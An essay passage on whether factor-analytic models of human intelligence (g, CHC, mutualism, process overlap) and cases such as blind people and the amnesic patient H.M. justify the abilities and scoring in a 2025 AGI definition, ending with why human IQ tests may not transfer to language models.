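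The correlations don't show whether people differ in degree or in kind. Personality researchers usually describe people by their positions on five factors. According to Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, a model with six types of person and no factors could produce the same correlations.

### Rival models of human abilities

Psychologists have more evidence than a single table of correlations, but they still disagree about which factors make up human intelligence. In 2005 Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard proposed the verbal-perceptual-rotation (VPR) model, which places g at the top, two levels of narrower abilities at the bottom, and three very broad factors in between: verbal ability, perceptual ability and the ability to rotate images in the mind. *Cognitive abilities independent of IQ correlate with regional brain structure*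 notes that they developed the model from 42 tests taken by 436 adults, and that it fitted those data better than the division into fluid and crystallised intelligence from which the CHC model descends. *Clarifying process versus structure in human intelligence*, a 2006 paper by Johnson and Gottesman, is subtitled "Stop talking about fluid and crystallized".

A model usually fits the data it was built on, so comparing models on other data is more informative. *Comparing Models of Intelligence in Project TALENT* (Major, Johnson and Deary, 2012) fitted the competing models to results from a nationally representative study of American high school students in 1960. The VPR model again fitted better than the CHC model. Johnson had helped to develop the VPR model, so a similar result from an independent team would be stronger evidence. Still, if Hendrycks and colleagues had based the AGI Score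 on the VPR model, image rotation would have been one of three main headings. In the CHC model, it is part of visual processing, which is one of the AGI Score's ten headings.

Researchers also dispute how much the broad abilities add to g. The developers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery designed its tests to measure nine broad abilities and had little interest in a general factor. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* recounts that when Carroll reanalysed the results, most of the tests loaded more heavily on g than on the abilities they were supposed to measure. The general factor accounted for 59% of the tests' shared variance, and the nine broad abilities together accounted for 41%.

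Fluid reasoning may not be separate from g. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) discusses a review of 14 studies in which the correlation between the two was never below 0.93. The one study large enough to settle the question found them identical, and most of the others were too small to detect a difference. If the two are the same, the AGI Score does include g, as on-the-spot reasoning with a weight of 10%.

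### The same g from different batteries

The general factor has held up much better than the list of abilities below it. Johnson and colleagues estimated g separately from each of their three batteries and found that the three versions correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. These correlations are between factors in a statistical model that allows for noise in the tests, so they are higher than the correlations between people's actual scores would be. According to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a later study with five batteries got much the same result.

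The test batteries differed in whether they produced a verbal or a spatial factor, but they produced almost the same g. This is a slight problem for the 2025 definition, which uses the broad abilities and leaves g out.

The positive manifold appears in many populations, but its strength varies. Kovacs and Conway cite a comparison of countries that found g explained less of the variance in countries with higher average scores on international tests. They also report that g explains more of the variance among low scorers than among high scorers, and that correlations between tests have weakened as average scores have risen over the generations. These patterns could occur if g were a part of the mind, but also if it were a statistic that depends on who takes the test.

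### Between people and within one person

Borsboom and colleagues argue that factor analysis supports the claim that Einstein would score higher than John because Einstein is more intelligent than John. This is more modest than the claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without extraordinary intelligence, which seems to be about something in Einstein's head that helped to produce the equation.

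They imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test and reaching the question "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …?" Einstein reads the numbers, keeps them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes down 13. This process involves perception, memory and insight, but there is no step where Einstein applies general intelligence. That term describes how he compares with other people, and the factor model was made for such comparisons.

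A pattern between people can be the reverse of the pattern within each person. Good typists are faster and more accurate than bad ones, so across people speed goes with accuracy. But any typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. Someone who had only compared different typists might wrongly conclude that typing faster would make a person more accurate.

The two patterns do match for some characteristics, such as height, the example Borsboom and colleagues use. Einstein can reach a higher shelf if he wears platform shoes, and so can a taller person who takes his place. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like that. In simulations that Borsboom and colleagues describe, the structure varied between individuals, so one person's scores might follow a single factor and another's might follow two. A simple model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people extremely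 well, even when most of the individuals had some other structure. A researcher who saw only the good fit would have had no reason to suspect that the model didn't describe most of the individuals.

Weinberger disputes the argument, holding that if a factor causes anything, it must do so within a person. Borsboom (2017) replies in *What is causal about individual differences?* and credits the criticism with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are. Even Arthur Jensen, for decades the leading defender of g, drew the same basic distinction as Borsboom and colleagues. In a passage that Kovacs and Conway quote, he wrote that observing one person can reveal a mental process, but that only observing several people can reveal a factor.

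Brain injuries give more direct evidence about how an individual mind is built. Damage to one area can ruin someone's spatial ability and spare their verbal ability, and damage to another can do the opposite. Kovacs and Conway argue that if people used the same general ability for vocabulary tests and for rotating shapes, an injury should not be able to take away one skill and leave the other. A defender of g can answer that the injury damaged a more specific ability that the task also needs. That is possible, but then g explains little about what the patient has lost.

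### Three ways to do without a general ability

If people don't use one general ability for everything, there are at least three other possible explanations for why their scores on different tests are positively correlated.

The oldest comes from the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that a large number of completely unrelated elements could produce a general factor. Suppose the mind has 100 small elements, all equally important and all independent, so that being strong in one says nothing about being strong in another. Each test uses a random selection of them. If Test A uses 64 elements and Test C uses 36, they will have about 23 in common, because C's 36 will include about 64% of A's kind. The correlation is the number in common divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

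23.04 / √(64 × 36) = 0.48

This is the correlation between tests A and C in the invented example that introduced factor loadings, where A had a loading of 0.8 on a single factor and C had 0.6. If B uses 49 elements and D uses 25, the other correlations in that table also come out the same, on average. Each test's loading is the square root of the share of the elements it uses. One factor fits these correlations perfectly even though no general ability produced them.

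Shalizi ran a larger version on a computer, with 1,000 simulated people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of the abilities were used in all 11 tests, yet a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. The 48% was higher than usual, since the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. Shalizi also admits that the simulated data were unrealistic in passing the check, because real intelligence tests fail it.

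Thomson's idea has other difficulties. If correlations depend on shared elements, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should correlate very strongly, but they correlate only modestly, and some tests that look unrelated correlate more. If each element serves many tests, an injury that destroys some elements should impair performance on many tests, but real injuries often have very specific effects. Such injuries are also a problem for the theory that people use one general ability.

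Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, start from a different idea, which they call mutualism. Abilities begin life unrelated and then help one another to grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where a healthy lake may have clear water, many plants and many fish without having any single quality that causes all three. For each ability *i*:

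growth of *x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(*M* × sum of the other *x*'s)/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of the ability, *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the level at which it would stop if it got no help. *M* is the strength of the help. Growth ends when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + *M* × (sum of the other *x*'s)

In the main simulation there were 16 abilities and *M* was 0.05. Solving the 16 equations together gives

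*x*ᵢ = (*K*ᵢ + 0.2 × sum of all the *K*'s) / 1.05

Every ability now contains the same sum, so the abilities correlate even if the *K*'s don't. With uncorrelated *K*'s that each have a variance of 1, the part in brackets has a variance of 2.04, and any two abilities share 1.04 of it. The correlation is therefore 1.04/2.04, or 0.51. Van der Maas and colleagues got about 0.5 for every pair, and the correlations vanished when they set *M* to zero.

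One person may have a high sum of the *K*'s because of an excellent memory, and another because of a gift for language, so the sum isn't a single thing that some people have more of, as g is supposed to be. The model can also produce broad abilities. When van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 abilities into four groups, and set the strength with which abilities help each other at 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups, they got four factors with a general factor above them, as in the CHC model. So the objection to treating g as a part of the mind applies to the broad abilities too. Mutualism has some support from studies of people as well as from simulations, since people with larger vocabularies go on to make bigger gains in reasoning, and people who reason better go on to make bigger gains in vocabulary.

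Kovacs and Conway's own theory, process overlap, is closer to Thomson's, but it separates specialised elements, such as those for handling words or shapes, from executive processes, which control attention and keep a goal in mind. Tests correlate because nearly all of them need executive processes. Different tests use different executive processes, however, so the theory still does not include a single general ability.

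A person must cope with both the executive and the specialised demands of a question to answer it correctly, so the chance of a right answer is the chance of coping with one multiplied by the chance of coping with the other. Suppose two people have a 90% and a 50% chance of coping with the spatial side of a puzzle. If both have a 90% chance of coping with the executive side, their chances of solving it are 81% and 45%. If both have only a 30% chance on the executive side, their chances fall to 27% and 15%. The difference in spatial ability hasn't changed, but weaker executive processes have reduced the gap between their chances of solving the puzzle from 36 percentage points to 12. This would explain why g is stronger among people with low scores.

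Experiments on "goal neglect" show what an executive failure looks like. People watched two streams of letters and digits, read out the letters from one stream, and had to switch streams when they saw a certain sign. Some didn't switch, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. This almost never happened to people with above-average scores on fluid reasoning, but it happened to nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average.

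In process overlap theory, g results from the correlations among test scores rather than causing them, much as a person's socioeconomic status sums up income, education and neighbourhood without causing any of them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of several specific abilities, which their model treats as real. Not all supporters of g regard this as an attack. One of them wrote a 2016 commentary titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory*.

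All three theories reproduce the positive manifold, and so does an ordinary general ability, so we can't use the positive manifold to decide between these explanations. The problem is especially bad for Thomson's theory. Kovacs and Conway quote a mathematical result that there is "no statistical means of distinguishing" it from a theory with a single g.

### Is g a myth?

Shalizi's essay uses this to attack g. If all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis must produce a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. This is a theorem about tables of positive numbers, so it holds whether or not the tests measure anything. Shalizi demonstrated it by filling a thousand tables with random positive correlations between five imaginary tests. On average, one factor accounted for 47% of the variance. Kovacs and Conway give 40 to 50% as the usual figure for g in real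 batteries. The comparison slightly favors Shalizi's argument, because real batteries have more tests, and the average dropped to 43% with six imaginary tests.

Shalizi adds that psychologists make the correlations positive by taking a new intelligence test seriously only if it correlates with an accepted one. Shalizi compares using factor analysis to find causes with telling the time from a stopped clock, which may be right but provides no evidence of the time.

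*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* has a strong answer to the charge that test designers created the positive manifold. Several of them were trying to avoid it. J. P. Guilford, an American psychologist who thought there might be as many as 160 separate abilities, reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations in his data were indistinguishable from zero. But his test-takers were mostly university students, who differ less than the general population. When another researcher corrected for this and other distortions, all the correlations were positive. The 42 tests in Johnson and colleagues' study came from three batteries by different designers, and all 861 correlations between them were positive too. Piaget had no interest in ranking children, yet scores on his tasks correlated highly with scores on a standard intelligence test. (That sample included an unusually large number of children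 with intellectual disabilities, which would have made the correlations higher.)

The post also objects to Shalizi's claim that the case for g rests only on correlations between tests. One study it cites measured g in British children at age 11 and compared it with their exam results about five years later. g explained 59% of the differences in mathematics results and 18% in art and design. These figures are a good reason to measure g, but they don't show that g has a single cause, because a sum of many independent abilities could also predict exam results.

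The reply is weakest on Johnson and colleagues' three matching g factors. According to the post, Thomson's theory implies that different batteries should give different g's, because they draw on different elements. But that follows only if the batteries draw on different parts of the mind. If every test draws on a random sample of the same large pool of elements, tests from different batteries have as much in common as tests from the same battery, and the g factors will match almost perfectly.

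The two sides disagree less about causes than their titles suggest. Shalizi allows that a single general cause could exist, and the reply allows that g may have many causes. The reply compares g to height, which is the sum of the lengths of many bones and still a good way to compare people. That comparison seems right, and it also shows why g is a poor guide to how a mind works. Height isn't a separate part of the skeleton, and g may not be a separate part of the mind. Differences in g among people also can't show what a non-human mind needs, just as people's heights can't show whether an octopus needs bones.

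### From a factor to a part

The CHC list remains good evidence of which abilities can differ within the same person. Someone with a huge vocabulary may be poor at mentally rotating shapes, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. This is a sensible reason to test an AI system on each ability separately before calling it human-level, and Hendrycks and colleagues need nothing more from factor analysis for that purpose. For a system built in another way, a new factor analysis would have to start from the differences among systems of its own kind, and it might separate abilities differently.

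Other methods are needed to tell whether a factor corresponds to a working part of the human mind. Brain injuries provide some evidence, since they can affect verbal and spatial ability differently, and likewise fluid reasoning and learned knowledge. Experiments also provide evidence. Shalizi, a critic of factor analysis, finds it impossible to explain how people perform in mental rotation experiments without supposing that they hold some kind of image in mind. Borsboom and colleagues recommend testing the same person repeatedly and analysing how that person's scores rise and fall together. This works for moods, but it can't show much about an ability that hardly changes from one month to the next.

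With enough work of this kind, psychologists might have a reliable list of the parts of the human mind, including the ones that everybody has. But even a complete list wouldn't show which parts other minds need. To find out whether a mind can be generally intelligent without a particular ability, researchers have to study minds that lack it.

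## Does general intelligence require vision, reading or the other listed abilities?

Millions of people lack at least one of the ten abilities in the 2025 definition. Some are blind or deaf, some have never learned to read, and a few can no longer form new memories. If a person can handle many kinds of problems without one of these abilities, general intelligence in the everyday sense doesn't require it.

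### Blind, deaf and deafblind people

Psychologists usually test blind people's intelligence by leaving out the tests that need eyesight. A tester can give the verbal part of the widely used Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale entirely aloud. It covers general information, vocabulary, comprehension, similarities between things, arithmetic and memory for strings of digits. According to *How Does Experience Modulate Auditory Spatial Processing in Individuals with Blindness?*, most studies have found that visually impaired people do about as well on this part as sighted people.

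In *The psychometric properties of the WISC-IV verbal comprehension and working memory indices*, Salih, Khalil and Bakhiet (2025) adapted the WISC-IV, an intelligence test for children, for 166 visually impaired pupils in Khartoum. They kept the verbal and working-memory tests, dropped the visual puzzles and the speed tests, and changed 46 of the 198 remaining questions. Nine questions now used objects the child could touch, and "Show me your foot" became "Where is your foot?"

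Blind children can have an unusual pattern of scores. *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?* compared blind and sighted pupils in South Africa and Austria. The blind pupils averaged higher than the sighted pupils for working memory (119 versus 105) and lower for verbal comprehension (83 versus 95).

These results can't settle whether intelligence requires vision, because a tester who drops the visual tests has already assumed that it doesn't. Touch-based tests are better evidence. Salih and colleagues mention a touch-based version of Raven's matrices from 1965, which its developers tried on 122 adults with almost no sight. *Standardized and Experimental Tools to Assess Spatial Cognition in Visually Impaired Children* describes a battery of touch tests taken by 59 blind or visually impaired children and 60 sighted ones. The scores yielded six factors, including spatial comprehension, which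 covers tasks such as comparing shapes, finding a location on a flat surface and recognising symmetry. People can evidently do by touch much of what psychologists classify as visual processing.

The AGI Score gives no credit for doing it by hand. The table gives the highest possible score, based on the published weights, for three minds that are perfect except for the abilities they lack. The text-only mind can read and write but has no other contact with the world.

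| Points lost | Blind adult | Deaf adult | Text-only mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Visual working memory | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory working memory | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Working memory across senses | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Highest possible score** | **86%** | **88%** | **72%** |

These totals assume that a mind without sight gets no points for generating images and a mind without hearing gets none for its voice. They also leave out smaller losses. The blind adult would lose 2 more points on reasoning puzzles in picture form, and 1 each on naming pictures quickly, redrawing a diagram from memory, and following a stream of pictures and a stream of sounds at once. That leaves 81%. The text-only mind has already lost the point for the two streams, but it would lose the other 4, plus 1 for remembering the plot of a film, which leaves 67%.

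One of the points the blind adult loses is for spatial navigation. The sample question is whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. Blind people could answer that about their own kitchens, but the test shows the kitchen in a video.

Helen Keller is a close human counterpart to the text-only mind. She lost her sight and hearing before the age of two, learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it. He didn't think it would matter much that the machine might have no eyes or legs, because Keller had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow.

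Under the assumptions in the table, Keller could have scored at most 72%, even though she met the 2025 definition's standard of "a well-educated adult". This is the clearest evidence that the scoring procedure requires more than the definition it is supposed to apply.

Keller had touch, so her case doesn't show that a mind can do without senses altogether. Testers of deafblind children also rely on touch. *Cognitive Assessment of Children Who Are Deafblind* warns that when a tester departs from the standard procedure, the usual scores may underestimate or overestimate a child's potential.

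### People who cannot read

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so for most of human history nobody could read. A member of a society without writing would lose 10 points for reading and writing and 2 for doing them quickly. Without schooling, they would lose another 8 points for algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and 6 for science, social science and history. Even if the tester read all the remaining questions aloud in that person's language, they could score at most 74%.

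It would be absurd to conclude that people became generally intelligent when they invented writing. They must have been intelligent already to invent it.

Unlike blindness, illiteracy can be overcome with lessons. The AGI Score measures what a system can do when tested and gives no credit for what it could learn. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that uneducated people fall short because the chosen standard is an educated adult. That is fair, but it makes reading and calculus requirements for being educated rather than for having general intelligence, which is what allows people to learn them.

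### People who cannot form new memories

In 1953, surgeons removed part of both temporal lobes from the brain of Henry Molaison, known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer remember the events of his daily life. In *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957), the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that his IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation. They found no loss of perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. He scored only 67 on a separate memory scale, and he got none right when he had to learn pairs of unrelated words, however often he practised.

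H.M.'s IQ stayed normal for the rest of his life. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports an IQ of 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven other patients with severe memory loss from damage to the hippocampus, a structure inside the temporal lobe. Their average IQ was 105, and only their memory was impaired.

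An otherwise perfect test-taker with H.M.'s condition would score at most 90%, losing all ten points for long-term memory storage.

H.M. could still form some kinds of lasting memory. According to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*, he could learn new motor skills, and he gradually learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room. He was also an adult when he had the operation and had already acquired a vocabulary and general knowledge. His case therefore shows that a person can keep a normal IQ after losing the ability to store new facts, but not that anyone could develop normal intelligence without ever having had that ability.

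A normal IQ may also be the wrong evidence of general intelligence. An IQ test takes an hour or two, so test-takers hardly need to remember anything for long. *Hebb and Cattell* describes a 27-year-old man whose IQ rose from 83 to 94 after surgeons removed both frontal lobes. The psychologist Donald Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield concluded that intelligence tests were missing something, and suggested looking at how patients learn in social situations, adapt to drastic change and organise their own affairs.

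By those standards, H.M. had lost a great deal. He could solve a puzzle as well as ever, but he couldn't have run a business or followed a court case, because he would have started each day with no memory of the work he had already done. General intelligence requires lasting memory for problems that take weeks, though not for those that fit into one sitting. It doesn't require vision, because a blind person can run a business.

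### Judging flight by seagulls

The philosophical version of the problem predates the 2025 definition. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagined two philosophers trying to define flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and staying up, because clouds and kites do. They also reject having wings and feathers, because penguins have both and can't fly. They give up on a definition and agree on a test instead. They will watch a seagull and a candidate machine on two radar screens, and accept that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which.

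Anything that passes the island's test must be able to fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail it. The philosophers accept this and say that failing doesn't show that something can't fly. French used the story to criticize the Turing test, which a machine passes if an interrogator can't distinguish its typed answers from a person's. French argued that the Turing test detects only human intelligence, just as the island's test detects only flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull".

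The AGI Score is less strict than the seagull test. It sets only minimum standards, so a system can be far better than a human at mathematics and still get full marks, whereas a jet fails the seagull test because it flies too fast. The AGI Score also gives partial credit, whereas French complained that the Turing test does not measure degrees of intelligence.

But both tests penalize a candidate for lacking features that the ability itself may not require. If a flight test gave ten points each for features such as feathers, flapping and landing on water, a helicopter would lose points for having no feathers, even though it can fly. A text-only mind similarly loses points for having no eyes. Unlike the islanders, who drew no conclusion from a failure, Hendrycks and colleagues draw one from GPT-5's score of 57%.

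French suggested that a better account of general intelligence would be based on how well something categorizes things, learns new concepts and adapts old ones to new surroundings. None of these criteria specifies a sense organ.

### When does a workaround count as the ability?

A mind that lacks an ability may get the same results in another way. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when an AI system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness, and they think contortions create a false impression of generality. In one of their two main examples, developers paste entire collections of documents into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, because the model can't store what it learned earlier. In the other, developers let models search the internet because models misremember facts.

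The scoring rules are designed to prevent both workarounds. Tests of long-term storage must take place in a new session, often after 48 hours' worth of other experience, with external tools off. The rules also forbid searching during tests for made-up facts.

A critic on LessWrong asked why, in that case, a model may write out its reasoning step by step before answering, since that also uses a strength (writing) to make up for a weakness (logic). GPT-5 took the test in a mode that sometimes does this, and nobody called it a contortion. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts are inefficient and expensive. The critic replied that training a language model is too, so by that standard the models should get zero for everything.

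People also compensate. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* found that blindness had less effect on children's understanding of other people's thoughts when their language skills were better. A blind child who works out from a conversation what someone else believes can understand other people's thoughts, and nobody says that the child's language is masking a missing ability.

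Neither side states a rule for deciding when a workaround counts as having an ability and when it hides a gap. A reasonable rule would be that it counts if it works across the whole range of tasks for which people use the ability, not just part of it, and under the conditions in which people use it.

By this rule, a long context doesn't count as lasting memory if, as Hendrycks and colleagues report, it breaks down on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information. If a later system could reliably use ten years of conversation held in its context, this objection would no longer apply. Internet search can replace memory for public facts while the connection works, but not memory of what a colleague said last Tuesday, unless the system keeps its own notes. Written reasoning counts as reasoning because it works on a wide range of unfamiliar problems. It takes time, but the definition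 already accounts for that by counting long thinking against a system in the speed tests.

The rule therefore supports most of Hendrycks and colleagues' decisions, though for a reason other than cost. It doesn't support their decision to allow search for questions about current affairs but not for checking whether Napoleon ever campaigned in South Africa, because people look up both.

Some of the disagreement comes from using one test for two purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues want to find a system's weak points, so they are right to switch off its tools. To decide whether the system is generally intelligent, graders should leave on whatever it normally uses. Similarly, an optician asks patients to take off their glasses to find out what is wrong with their eyes, but a driving examiner lets them keep their glasses on to find out whether they can drive.

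### A mind in four parts

The LessWrong critic also borrowed an example from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which features wolf-like animals called tines. A single tine is about as clever as a wolf, but four or five together exchange thoughts by high-pitched sound and become one person, as intelligent as a human. The critic imagines an AI system built the same way, from four parts that are stupid on their own, and argues that it would be an AGI but would fail the test because the test lets graders switch off parts of a system.

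The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The rules tell graders to disable external tools, but a grader who regarded the four parts as one system would leave them all on. Surgeons damaged H.M.'s memory by removing parts of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, yet nobody proposes to exclude what the hippocampus contributes when testing ordinary people.

The example does show that the definition has no rule for where a system ends. A file in which a model keeps notes could be an external tool or part of the model's own memory, and ten points may depend on which it is. The rule for workarounds suggests treating a part as internal if it comes with the system and is available whenever the system works. That would include the other three tines and probably the file of notes, but not a human assistant brought in for the day of the test.

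### Which abilities survive?

Defenders of the list have two good replies to these cases. One is to read the abilities as functions that a mind could perform in various ways. Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes do this. They let a system draw with a virtual mouse because they don't assume that an AGI has a body, and they set the same kind of reasoning puzzle in both words and pictures to avoid favouring either. Their website also sorts the ten abilities into broader groups, one of which is simply "Perception". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) also supports a functional approach, arguing that the success of language models, which don't learn as humans do, suggests that AGI need not copy the brain's processes.

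The table shows what would be left of the list.

| Ability | Who manages without it | What survives as a function |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | People without schooling lack much of it | Some knowledge of the world the mind acts in |
| Reading and writing | Everyone before the invention of writing | Nothing |
| Mathematics | People without schooling lack most of it | Nothing beyond reasoning |
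| On-the-spot reasoning | No case above | All of it |
| Working memory | No case above lacks all of it | All of it, for any one kind of input |
| Long-term memory storage | H.M., for short problems | Needed for long problems |
| Long-term memory retrieval | No case above | Getting at what the mind has stored |
| Visual processing | Blind people | Some form of perception |
| Auditory processing | Deaf people | Some form of perception |
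| Speed | People who are slower than average | Enough speed for the task |

*Memory as Social Glue* illustrates the last row with K.C., a man who lost his memory in a motorcycle accident and also became somewhat slow in his movements, but whose general intellectual ability was intact. Slowness matters only when there is a deadline. A mind that took a week to write each sentence could still write a good book, but it could not drive safely.

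Reasoning remains a requirement for general intelligence, which is unsurprising, since solving unfamiliar problems is close to what people mean by the term. Finding that working memory and retrieval also remain requirements is more informative, although the evidence comes only from humans. A mind with a very different design might divide the functions of memory differently.

Under the functional interpretation, the requirement of "some form of perception" is so easy to meet that a text-only mind would qualify by reading, as would any computer with a keyboard. This interpretation also comes with no tests or pass marks, so anyone who adopts it must either drop the 27% and 57% figures or recalculate them using new tasks.

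The other reply is that the definition covers only human-level AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their list as abilities "frequently possessed by well-educated individuals". Most educated adults can see, hear, read and remember what happened yesterday, so all ten abilities belong on the list under this reading. Only some of the tasks, such as generating short videos, look out of place. A blind adult's score of 86% would then reflect only the undisputed fact that blind people differ from the typical adult.

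This reply works, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that general intelligence requires the ten abilities. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current language models already provide. For example, we don't check that a new colleague can solve a maze and keep a musical beat before we consider them generally intelligent. Whether human-level AI is the right target is a separate question, but if it is the target, a score below 100% shows only that a system falls short of a typical educated adult in some respect. We would need to know which points the system lost to judge whether it is generally intelligent, because losing ten points for poor reasoning is a much stronger reason for doubt than losing ten for being unable to hear.

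## Do high scores on human tests show general intelligence in a non-human system?

A blind adult or a text-only mind can be generally intelligent and still lose points on the AGI Score. A test can also give high marks to something that isn't generally intelligent. For example, a short computer program from 2003 scored an average of 96 on IQ tests.

### An IQ of 96 from 960 lines of code

Pritika Sanghi, an undergraduate at Monash University in Australia, spent about a quarter of a semester on a student project, a program that answered IQ test questions. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) explains how it worked. A user typed a question into a web page, and the program searched it for keywords. If it found "next" and "sequence" followed by a row of digits, for example, it treated the question as a number sequence. It then tried a list of rules, such as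 adding or multiplying by the same amount each time, until one fitted. One of the harder sequences it could continue was 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19 (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*). Each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two, plus 2, so the answer is 32.

The program could also find letters that complete one word and begin another. Given "wi" and "nt", it could answer "se", which makes "wise" and "sent". It did this by searching a list of 25,143 words.

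The program had no method for pictures, grids of numbers, compass directions, codes or finding the odd one out. When it couldn't attempt a multiple-choice question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average mark for guessing, a quarter of a mark if there were four options. They also retyped most of the questions in a format it could read.

The program scored between 59 and 112.5 on twelve tests from websites and popular books. Its average of 96 is close to the human average of 100, but that figure depends heavily on the eight tests by one psychologist, Hans Eysenck. The program averaged 106 on those and scored 108, 84, 60 and 59 on the other four. It did well on tests with plenty of mathematics and patterns, and badly on tests that relied on language and general knowledge.

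The program's IQ is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Even a score of 106 on Eysenck's tests, slightly above average for a person, doesn't make it slightly more intelligent than the average person. It couldn't hold a conversation or answer an unfamiliar type of question. It could have continued the sequence in Borsboom and colleagues' Einstein example because Sanghi had given it the rule of adding the previous two numbers, whereas Einstein would have had to notice that pattern himself.

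### Detterman's challenge

In February 2011, IBM's computer Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In *A challenge to Watson*, Douglas Detterman (2011), the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed that intelligence researchers write a new battery of tests for Watson, or any similar machine, and calculate a real IQ score for it. At the first of the challenge's two levels, programmers could supply the computer with data and decide afterwards how to organise it. At the second, they would have to supply all the algorithms first, and the computer would have to organise the information by itself, as people do. Detterman doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon.

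Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that Sanghi and Dowe had already done so eight years earlier. They thought the program might qualify only for the first level, but noted that it had also passed tests that were new to it, which was closer to what the second level required.

They conceded that Detterman's colleagues could write a battery that the average person would pass and the program would fail. But programmers would then improve the program, and the psychologists would need another battery. Websites were already in this kind of race with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove they are human. Reading them takes no great intelligence, but web designers chose the task because people could do it and computers couldn't. A battery that psychologists chose for the same reason would distinguish humans from programs without measuring intelligence.

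Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a test's loading on g in one population can't be applied to a very different one, so psychologists couldn't reliably identify unintelligent machines by using the tests with the highest loadings. The method works for arithmetic, which has a fairly low loading and is easy for computers. But completing a series has a high loading in people, and Sanghi's program could do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low loading, yet computers found it hard.

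Their reply shows that an ordinary human IQ score can mean very little when the test-taker isn't human. The program probably wouldn't have done well on Detterman's battery, and the reply doesn't show otherwise.

### Why a test may work only for people

Intelligence tests depend on correlations in the population that takes them. Similarly, shoe size is a fair guide to reading ability among primary school children, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it is almost useless among adults. Psychologists ask people to continue number sequences because those who do it well tend to be good at many other things, not because the skill itself is important. Sanghi's program was good at number sequences but not at any of those other things.

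Psychologists have a formal condition for using the same test in different groups, called measurement invariance. It holds when members of different groups with the same ability have the same chances of each test score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take their definition from a 1993 paper by the statistician William Meredith:

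*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, group) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

Here *X* is the test score, *ξ* is the ability and *y* is a particular level of that ability. *F* is the distribution of scores among test-takers who meet the conditions after the vertical line. The equation means that test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

To compare groups, researchers add a starting level to the one-factor model of a test score:

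score = starting level + loading × ability + remainder

Measurement invariance requires the starting level, the loading and the distribution of the remainder to be the same in every group. Researchers usually check first whether the same questions belong to the same factors in each group, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the starting levels match. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a difference between two groups' average scores can't be interpreted until the test has passed all three checks.

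Digit span, a common test of working memory, shows what can go wrong. A psychologist reads out a list of digits and the test-taker repeats it. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gives the human span as 7 digits, plus or minus 2. Suppose that each extra standard deviation of working memory adds one digit:

span = 7 + 1 × ability + remainder

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park et al., 2025) reports that six language models were almost perfect on the test even with 50 digits. By the human formula, a span of 50 would put a model's working memory 43 standard deviations above the human average, but the formula probably doesn't apply to models. A person has to remember the digits after hearing them, while a model still has them in its context window and can copy them. Even if some of the models had much better working memory than others, their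 scores would hardly differ, so the test would have a loading of about zero.

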